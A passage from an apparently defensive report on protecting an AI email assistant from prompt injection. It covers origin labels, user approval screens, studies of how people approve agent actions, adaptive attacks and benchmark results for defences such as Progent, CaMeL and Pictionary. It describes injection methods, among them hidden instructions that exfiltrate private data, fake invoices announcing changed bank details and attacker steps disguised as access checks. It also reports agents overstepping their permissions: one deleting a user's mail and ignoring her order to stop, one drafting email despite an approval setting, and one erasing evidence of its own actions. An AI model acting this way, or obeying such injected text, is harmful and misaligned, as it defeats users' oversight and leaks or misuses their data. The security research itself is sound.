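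Delays are harder to hide. If the assistant processes every email about a project before it replies, a slow reply suggests there are many. Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks through such side channels in their own system. The software could send email replies only at fixed times, which would hide most differences of a few seconds or minutes, and few people would notice the wait.

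### The honest reply

Tagged Dual LLM is secure because the attacker never receives anything. The model has read the private notes, so its reply is labelled private even if it says only "Tuesday at ten suits me", and the monitor refuses to send it. Dongol describes this as a tradeoff of the design. The label is based on what the model read, and the software can't determine whether the notes affected what it wrote.

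Alice's follow-up has the same problem. If the assistant writes it from the transcript alone, the supplier is allowed to read everything that went into it, so the message can go out. If the assistant first searches her inbox to match what she wrote last week, it may also find the competing quotation, and the policy will then block the whole message. A careful plan would therefore search only her correspondence with this supplier. Even when the labels don't block anything, a designer can use them to see which sources a message can safely use.

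Costa and colleagues describe another remedy, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. The software looks for the inputs that influenced the model's answer, then runs the model again with only those. If the competing quotation made no difference to the follow-up, the model writes the second version without it, and that version can have a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues didn't test this remedy.

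Some messages need both sources. Alice may want to tell the supplier that she has a better offer, without saying whose it is or how much better. That sentence depends on the competing quotation, so only Alice is permitted to read it. Whether it gives away too much is a business decision that no label records, so the software must either block the message or ask Alice.

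## Actions the message must decide, and approval by the user

"If this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" and "pay the attached invoice" are ordinary requests to an assistant. In both cases Alice deliberately leaves part of the decision to the sender, who determines whether there is a meeting and when, or how much her company pays and to which account. To give more exact instructions, she would have to read the message herself, and then she would hardly need the assistant.

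Several of the earlier designs protect Alice by making the assistant's actions *A* depend on her request *r* and not on the untrusted text *x*. This can't work when the right action depends on *x*. Suppose one email proposes Tuesday and another proposes Thursday. Alice's request is the same both times, but the correct calendar entries differ, so an assistant whose actions depend only on *r* must get at least one wrong. Text-only output and a fence both prevent the entry, and a fixed plan with a branch for meeting requests lets the email determine which branch runs.

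An executor script can still limit the damage, for instance by accepting only tentative calendar entries of up to an hour, but it can't distinguish a false meeting request from a real one. Likewise, someone who wants Alice's company to pay him can simply send an invoice.

Sometimes ordinary code can decide whether to act on an email by checking it against records that outsiders can't change. If the company pays only invoices that match an open order and an account number already in its books, the email merely selects which order to pay. This check doesn't help with a new supplier, or with a message saying that an existing supplier has changed banks, which could be fraudulent.

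### Alice's jobs compared

The four jobs Alice gave her assistant after the call differ in how much they have to depend on the supplier's words and in how easily she can reverse the result. The table also includes the invoice for comparison.

| Job | What the supplier's words must decide | Can Alice reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the call | Most of the text, but no action | Nothing to reverse, unless she acts on a false summary |
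| Create tasks | Which tasks, and their deadlines | Yes, until somebody carries them out |
| Book the next meeting | The time, and perhaps the guests | The calendar entry, but not the invitations |
| Send the follow-up | Which questions it answers, but not who receives it | No |
| Pay an invoice | The amount and the account | Rarely |

An action can depend heavily on the supplier's message and still carry little risk. The assistant can let the message determine much of Alice's task list because she can delete what she doesn't want. The message has less influence over the follow-up, since Alice named the recipient before the assistant read anything, but a wrong sentence can't be taken back once it is sent. A designer can split booking a meeting into two actions. The assistant could add a tentative entry to Alice's calendar without asking, as long as nobody else can see it, and get her approval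 before inviting anyone.

### Asking the user

The remaining actions usually require Alice's approval. Software outside the model holds back a tool call, shows it to her and runs it only if she agrees. In terms of Biba's rule, she endorses a value that came from an outsider. Narisetty and colleagues describe endorsement through a trusted channel as the only permitted way for untrusted data to lead to a consequential action.

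Code has to trigger the request for the user's approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was just text in the model's context, and no software enforced it.

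Commercial products don't always make clear which kind of asking they do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model operates a browser on OpenAI's computers, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it created an email draft under that setting without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

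### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval can cover a tool or one particular call to it. Dongol compares the two in an assistant that repeatedly reads an email, receives the reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. The assistant's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

In the first version, Tool Approval, each approval permits the next use of the mail tool, whatever the arguments. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data, and the model follows it after Alice has approved her reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the call, so the attacker receives the data. When the plan then tries to send Alice's reply, the monitor blocks it because the injected call has used up the approval.

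In the second version, Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call. Let *v* be the reply she approved and *s* the private data. An injected call that tries to send *s* now succeeds only if *s* = *v*, and then the attacker receives exactly what Alice meant to send. Dongol proves that this assistant is relatively secure (it leaks nothing that an assistant that ignores injections wouldn't) against every injection that calls the mail tool, provided the model eventually stops following injections. The assistant eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else. This is better than the labelled assistant in the last section, which also blocked the honest reply.

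The proof doesn't hold against an attacker who can time the messages. If *s* = *v*, the injected call sends the reply one step earlier than the plan would have, so an attacker who notices the difference learns that the private data is identical to the reply. This hardly matters for a long document, but it might for a short secret, because an attacker who could influence Alice's replies could test one guess with each reply. Sending messages at fixed times, the remedy for other delays, should help here too.

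The user's approval has to cover everything that affects what the recipient gets. Suppose Alice approves an email with the attachment `forecast.pdf`, and the agent replaces the file's contents before sending it. The arguments haven't changed, but Alice never saw the file that was sent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying the approval to the actual tool, file and recipient, and checking again if the arguments change after the review. For attachments, the software could store a fingerprint of the file when the user approves it and refuse to send any file that doesn't match.

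None of this depends on the model, but it all depends on Alice. The theorem treats whatever she approves as right.

### What people approve

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people do this job. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

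The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person twelve requests, half of them harmful. The groups saw different screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
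| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information, and were only slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate ones. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

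Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The conditions should have made them suspicious, since half the requests were attacks and they had no other work to finish. Alice might see one harmful request after several hundred good ones, on a busy afternoon. But the participants were unpaid and had nothing to lose, so some may have been less careful than Alice would be with her own mail.

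Some of the harmful requests were visibly wrong, for instance because they went to a forbidden recipient. Participants with the full log approved 10 of 40 such requests, and those with the rearranged facts approved 7 of 40. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen. These groups are too small to compare, but they show that printing the recipient on the screen doesn't guarantee that people check it.

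People are even worse at noticing trouble when no one asks them to judge anything. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised, without telling them that the study was about security. In one task, a malicious email made a mail agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" among people who saw a single notice at the start. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than other people. The study measured whether people noticed anything unusual, not whether they would approve the agent's actions, but users who notice nothing unusual have no reason to deny approval.

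Attackers can also ask for things that sound helpful. Yan had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, calendar and travel. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide about every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Of these people, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it read their bank transactions or private messages. This suggests that many people will agree to something they never asked for if the reason is plausible. The 40.3% isn't an error rate, though, because the study had no attacker and some participants may have wanted the extra help.

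### Fatigue

Asking for approval too often makes these problems worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and people's files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the question gave too little information for the user to answer it sensibly. Some reports fall into both groups. Most of these agents were not mail assistants, and a collection of failures can't show how often approval works, but users of any product that asks too often seem likely to turn on automatic approval, with similar failures.

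*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide about permissions, warns against reading a long record of approvals as growing trust. It suggests that habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving may explain the record equally well. A product that stopped asking Alice for approval after her fiftieth "yes" might therefore be responding only to her fatigue.

Careful reading also takes time. The median decision with Hossain and colleagues' best screen took 33 seconds. At that rate, somebody who answers eighty emails a day would spend about 44 minutes on approvals. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action took about eight seconds for each, which is practical but too short to read an email properly and check where its contents came from.

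### What an approval screen has to show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most current products print the raw command on a single line when they ask for approval, and that some ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user to guess what the action is.

The approval screen should show the actual address the message will go to. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a test where a user asks for a sales report to be sent to a colleague, Lisa Wong. The inbox contains two messages signed with her name, and the newer one comes from a lookalike Gmail address. An ordinary agent replied to that one and sent the report outside the company. An approval screen that read "Send the sales report to Lisa Wong?" would not have helped, because both senders used that name. The design that succeeded took her address from the user's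 contacts and revealed only the message from that address. Similarly, an approval screen can show the full address and whether Alice has ever written to it, with code doing the lookup.

She also needs to see the entire message, including any Bcc recipients and attachments, because an attacker could put harmful text below a short preview. The message needs to appear as plain text that loads no images.

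The labels described in the last section can supply the origin of each part. For Alice's follow-up, the screen might contain this:

```
You asked:       "send the supplier a follow-up"
To:              full address (in your contacts, 14 earlier messages)
Message:         the complete text
Model had read:  transcript of today's call
                 quotation from the other supplier
Undo:            not possible after sending
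```

The model writes the message, and code fills in all the other lines. If the model could describe its own action, an attacker who controlled it would also control the description, and Alice would read "a short thank-you note" above the competitor's prices. Hossain and colleagues' software therefore records the agent's calls itself and never uses the agent's account of them. It also quotes the user's original restriction word for word, states the calls' combined effect in one sentence, and links that sentence to the recorded steps. If part of the record is missing, the screen shows the gap. The line about undoing is based on *Let the Agent Do It?*, which proposes stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

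The fourth line is the most valuable and the hardest to get right. It has to cover everything the model read, as an origin label does, so it works only if the assistant reads little. If the assistant searches the whole inbox before each reply, the competing quotation will appear on every screen, and Alice will soon stop noticing it.

A confident but wrong statement could mislead Alice more than no statement would. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger but haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is false. In a separate test, their tracking software flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions and wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless ones.

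They also let that software block actions without asking anybody. In runs with one agent, harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small models, and these runs aren't comparable with the decisions people made. Still, the results support the researchers' advice to let code handle whatever it can decide and to save people's attention for uncertain cases. For example, code can enforce a rule that the auditor may receive only totals, so Alice doesn't need to make that judgement every month.

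Designers also need to decide what the "deny" button blocks. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to one method. But if Alice refuses to send a paragraph by email, she doesn't want the assistant to put it in a calendar invitation instead. After a refusal, the software could block everything else that would reach that recipient until Alice starts a new session.

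### Standing rules

Alice could answer some questions once, in advance. She might decide that meeting requests from known customers go straight into her calendar and that the assistant never forwards mail to a new address. She would make these decisions before an attacker could try to persuade her, and code could apply them every time.

People seem reluctant to commit themselves like this. A second group in Yan's study set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions when the assistant asked. The number of questions fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time after including the time spent setting up the rules.

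The group with rules also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, 39.6% compared with 59.6% among people who decided on everything. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules ran automatically, and participants personally approved the other 133. When the assistant asked them, they agreed 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that somebody had already checked the requests that reached them, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also recruited some participants later for this group only, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Participants in every group felt about equally in control.

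A rule that trusts known senders has the same gap as a list of permitted recipients, because the supplier qualifies under both. It is worth having against strangers, but it should limit the action as well as the sender. "Anyone I have written to may get a tentative entry in a free hour of my own calendar" is reasonably safe even if the supplier is dishonest, but "Always trust this supplier" is not.

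*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but silently widens the scope of trust. Alice may press it for a harmless reply and forget that the resulting rule also covers attachments. She should be able to find the rule and withdraw it. Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed, however, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, they found no way to revoke access to a folder within a session that already had it.

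### Delayed sending

Some mail programs wait a few seconds before sending a message so that the writer can change her mind. An assistant could tell Alice what it is about to send, wait an hour, and send it unless she objects. On an ordinary day she wouldn't have to reply, and she could glance through ten waiting messages together, which makes an odd one easier to spot.

If messages go out after a delay unless Alice cancels them, one she never looks at will be sent, whereas requiring her approval would leave it unsent. An attacker who knows this will write when she is asleep or on a flight. The delay could count only her working hours, but she might spend those in meetings. The notice must also reach her by a route that the agent can't tamper with, because the mail agent in Li and colleagues' experiment deleted the evidence of what it had sent.

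Delaying outgoing messages can prevent some attacks even if the user never reviews them. Many login codes expire within minutes, so a stolen code sent an hour late is usually worthless. But a competitor's quotation would be just as useful to a supplier the next day. Delay therefore suits routine mail that contains little sensitive information, such as a confirmation of a date, but is a poor replacement for approval when the model has read anything confidential. It also slows the conversations people most want to delegate, such as settling a time for lunch over several short replies.

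### Asking only about what Alice can't undo

The software can ask the user for approval less often if it doesn't ask about actions that do little harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then permits those on a low-risk list, and passes the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by whether the user can reverse them and how much damage a mistake would do. Coarse categories delay safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

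The main danger is putting a tool in the wrong category, especially if a model does the sorting. In a separate test, Yan had a language model classify tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time. The model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. An assistant for mail and meetings has few enough tools for a programmer to sort them by hand, which is safer.

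The programmer also has to sort actions by who can see the result. Adding an entry to a calendar that the supplier can see is an outgoing action, so it should need approval even if Alice can delete the entry later.

Suppose the call with the supplier produced three tasks, a meeting and the follow-up email. If the assistant asked about everything, Alice would answer six questions, because the meeting involves both a calendar entry and an invitation. If it asks only about outgoing actions, it adds the tasks and a private, tentative calendar entry without asking, and she reviews only the invitation and the email. She can spend half a minute on each of two approval screens a day. Somebody with eighty replies to send would still have eighty screens, and would have to choose between letting the assistant send a narrower set of replies automatically from templates and approving replies without really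 reading them.

Paying the invoice is still difficult even if Alice has only one question to answer and unlimited time. If the supplier's bank details are new, everything she would need to check came from the email, so at best the screen can accurately show her what the sender claims. She still has to call the supplier on a known number.

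## What tests show about refusal and restriction

Alice would need few of these restrictions if her assistant's model reliably refused to follow outsiders' instructions. The assistant could keep all its tools, and she would have nothing to approve. For several years, developers have trained models to refuse such instructions, and researchers have tested both the models and the restrictions on simulated mail, banking and chat. The results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

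### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs a defence against attacks written beforehand, often before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, or watches which attempts fail, and changes the wording in response. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Two of the defences only change the text the model receives. *Spotlighting* adds special markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

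The other ten defenses included filters and models trained on earlier attacks. The original papers on most of the twelve reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Some of the twelve address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, so not all of these results concern prompt injection.

The automated attacks all work in much the same way. A program proposes wordings, scores each one, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One text that defeated sandwiching presented the attacker's action as an access check that the assistant had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's task didn't help, because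 the attacker's step looked like part of it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some attacks, the model's weights, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Alice's supplier has no such resources, but the contestants relied on their own ingenuity and eventually succeeded in every scenario.

In an earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, 839 participants wrote messages meant to make a simulated mail assistant send an email its user hadn't requested. During the winter of 2024–25, they submitted about 208,000 different attempts against several models and defences, and could revise their wording after each failure. The models are now old, so the contest is mainly of historical interest. Other researchers can reuse the attempts, which the organisers published, but only as another fixed test.

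Adaptive attacks have since become easy to run. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an injection, with only its success or failure as feedback, then propose a reason for the result and try again. Six rounds were enough to weaken defenses substantially. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

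In one of these cases, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack gave orders to the AI, and the PIGuard filter removed them. The adaptive version used the same trick that fooled the accounts clerk in the invoice fraud from the last section. It looked like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payment details had changed. Nothing in it read like an instruction to an AI, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

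Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. Against the agent with PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54.2% when what the agent found determined the action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". If Alice tells her assistant to do what the supplier asked for, she is making the second kind of request.

### Why risk grows with attempts

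An attacker who fails once can try again, so a success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to judge a model by. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63.0% within 100.

The attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is

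1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 4.7%, this gives a 38% chance of at least one success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures also rise substantially with more attempts, but they are lower, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, the attacker succeeds early, while in others attacks keep failing, so later attempts add less than the average first-attempt success rate would suggest.

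Later models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison from July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded on the first attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
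|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Gray Swan also ran this test but may have used different attacks than it did on Opus 4.5, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% may not be entirely due to the model. The gap between companies is large enough to matter to a buyer. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor, whose rate was 20.8%.

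A rate of 0.2% is low for Alice but less so for the company that makes her assistant. If a criminal sends 10,000 users one email each, with an attack as effective as those in the test, about 20 assistants will obey it. The supplier has only one target but can try many times, since every email, invitation and remark in a meeting is another attempt.

The same model can also look strong in one setting and weak in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when it was writing code in a restricted environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. (These two percentages match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, so the test may have covered very few scenarios.)

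Published figures can be hard to compare even for one model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 1.4% of all the attacks the model encountered succeeded with its improved safeguards, and 8.0% without any safeguards. Gray Swan's 63.0% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works, which is closer to what Alice needs to know about a supplier who keeps trying.

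Prompt injection attacks against Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 scenarios tested, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an impressive result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the model will encounter, it would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

### Six thousand failed emails

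The best evidence that refusal can work in a mail assistant comes from a public challenge called hackmyclaw. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test copy of the personal agent OpenClaw, gave it secrets and invited people to extract them by email. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Irarrázaval spent $500 running the model, and Google suspended the account because it received too much mail.

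The agent used Opus 4.6, and its only protection was a few written rules. They told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data to outside addresses because of an email. The model didn't break these rules, although for the purposes of the challenge no software prevented it from doing so.

The 6,000 attempts were surely neither independent nor equally good, since many entrants will have tried the same well-known tricks. If they had been both, we could conclude that the success rate per attempt was probably below 0.05%. The 2,000 entrants also had a clear goal and no penalty for failing, which makes them a fair stand-in for the attackers most users will ever face, and a few years ago a determined amateur could have expected to succeed.

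However, the secret was unusually easy to protect, because the rules named the file that contained it and an assistant has no legitimate reason to email credentials to a stranger. Alice's competing quotation is harder to protect. She often sends documents to suppliers, so the assistant has to work out which ones this supplier may have. The challenge also measured only whether the secret leaked, so an assistant that treated every message as an attack would have done equally well, even though it would have been useless for arranging a meeting.

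The challenge also didn't include the kind of attacker that Nasr and colleagues recommend testing against, one who puts heavy resources into a single target. MemGhost, the attack model described earlier, often planted false memories in OpenClaw even when it ran on models that had resisted every simple template. Willison thinks training has made injection attacks much harder, which matches his own experience. He still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't show what a more sophisticated attacker could achieve.

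### Showing the model pictures of text

*Render Before Reading*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes a new way to make models refuse instructions in untrusted text. Their defence, Pictionary, turns all such text into a picture of black letters on a white background before the model sees it, but leaves the user's request and the developer's instructions as ordinary text. Current models can read the picture well enough to summarise it, but are less likely to obey instructions in it.

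The researchers first gave six models two contradictory instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, one as text and the other as a picture. Each model followed either kind of instruction almost perfectly when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text between two and 300 times as often as the picture. This is probably because developers train models to follow instructions mostly with written examples, and use pictures mainly as things to describe.

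Seven security experts then spent 144 hours attacking the defence, at a cost of about $20,000, alongside two automated attackers. The researchers pooled every attack that had worked on any model and tried them all on each of the six models. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if at least one text from the pool worked. The first two columns of the table give results for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, and the last two give results for the pooled attacks on a selection of its banking tasks.

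| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, picture | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

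Pictures helped Haiku 4.5 a lot and Gemini hardly at all. For the two strongest models, the improvement is so small that it may be due to one case each. The table also shows that fixed tests can greatly understate a model's failure rate. Testing Haiku 4.5 with only the fixed attacks would have put its failure rate at 1.5%, but the pooled attacks broke it in nearly every case.

The defence is easy to install and doesn't require retraining the model. In the researchers' measurements, it at most doubled the cost of running an agent. Task success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on simulated customer service, but two of three models lost nine or ten points on programming tasks, where a single misread character can spoil the result. A mail assistant has the same problem with account numbers and email addresses, where a misread digit is hard to notice.

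Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already a picture, such as a scanned letter. It may also stop working as models change. The researchers trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, after which attacks through pictures succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. Developers have good reason to train models this way if they want agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

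### AgentDojo and Progent

Tests of restriction have mostly used AgentDojo, in which the agent's tool calls change a simulated mailbox or bank account. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as transferring money to another account. The attacker's text appears in an email, file or web page that the agent has to read. Code then checks the state of the simulation to determine whether each task succeeded. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, which form 629 pairs with the attacker's tasks.

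AgentDojo's standard attack is a template that presents the attacker's request as an important message from the user. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on templates like it. A low success rate for this attack may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar templates.

Progent, a restriction that researchers have tested on AgentDojo more than once, sets rules for individual tool calls. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every call against them. For Alice's errand, the rules might look like this:

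```
allow read_transcript
allow create_task
allow send_mail   if recipient is the supplier's address
deny everything else
```

Unlike a fixed plan, these rules let the agent choose its steps as it goes. But they don't track where an argument's value came from, so an email to the supplier containing the competing quotation would satisfy the third rule.

In its usual configuration, Progent can also change the rules during a task, because an agent often turns out to need another tool. The model that makes the change reads the results of tool calls, including the attacker's text. That text might manipulate the model into changing the rules in the attacker's favor, although it can't change how the code applies them.

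Narisetty and colleagues tested that weakness in June 2026. They reproduced Progent's tests using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model run on their own hardware, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. Besides the standard attack, they wrote one that described the attacker's action as a necessary and already authorised step, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. They repeated the experiment three times, and the results hardly varied. The columns for completed tasks show results under the standard attack.

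| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

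The office tasks are the ones that resemble Alice's work, but no attack on them succeeded even without Progent, so the results can't show how well it protects the agent. The researchers confirmed that the test worked. The agent had read an injected instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. Most of these tasks only required the agent to look something up, and it was apparently too limited to be distracted. Progent still halved the number of office tasks completed, with no measurable benefit.

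Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that one experiment can prove little. They used eight user tasks from each application and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. They wrote only one version of the adaptive attack, by hand, and think it may have failed because its polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, which is how the supplier would get the quotation. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this principle, and nobody had peer-reviewed the results.

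Progent did well against Ma and colleagues' automated attacks, which are a harder test. Across five models, 0.5% to 7.7% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0% to 1.8% against CaMeL, which combines a fixed program with origin labels. Rewording an injection helps against a filter that looks for suspicious sentences, but it doesn't change which account or address the software will accept. The attacker in this test never learned which defence it faced, so an expert who studied the rules might do better.

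### Retests on harder tasks

The AgentDyn tasks described earlier, which force the agent to change its plan along the way, are also harder in other ways. They average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer 33 tools instead of 20.

CaMeL scored zero with all four main models that Li and colleagues tried. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival system, had already reported that CaMeL failed all six of the tasks in AgentDojo that need a change of plan. Progent also did poorly with models other than GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it completed 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.7% for the undefended agent, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it completed 13.3%, compared with 60.0%. Li and colleagues explain that with so many tools, the model that writes the rules often grants access to the wrong ones. Over a long task these mistakes add up, until Progent has blocked nearly everything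 the agent still needs.

Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. The automated test required this, but it removed a restricted assistant's main way to handle an unexpected step. When CaMeL or Progent blocks a call that Alice wants, a real product could ask her. The scores therefore probably understate what these systems can do with a user present.

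Filtering also failed as a defence. With ProtectAI, a filter that removes suspected injections, three of the four agents each completed 1.7% of the tasks and the fourth completed none, because the filter also removed instructions that the agents needed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, had the best balance of task completion and security. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach. But those attacks were fixed, and Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign 96% of the time with adaptive attacks.

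Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reach a similar view after surveying 78 papers and testing eight defences. None of the eight was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. They think many defences look good because the usual tests leave out tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. A defence can pass those tests by ignoring everything outsiders write.

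### Whether better models are enough

People who think better models will solve the problem can cite Ma and colleagues' results. The table compares three of the five models they tested on banking, chat and travel tasks, with no defence and with each of two restrictions. The first figure is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the success rate of the adaptive attacks.

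| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

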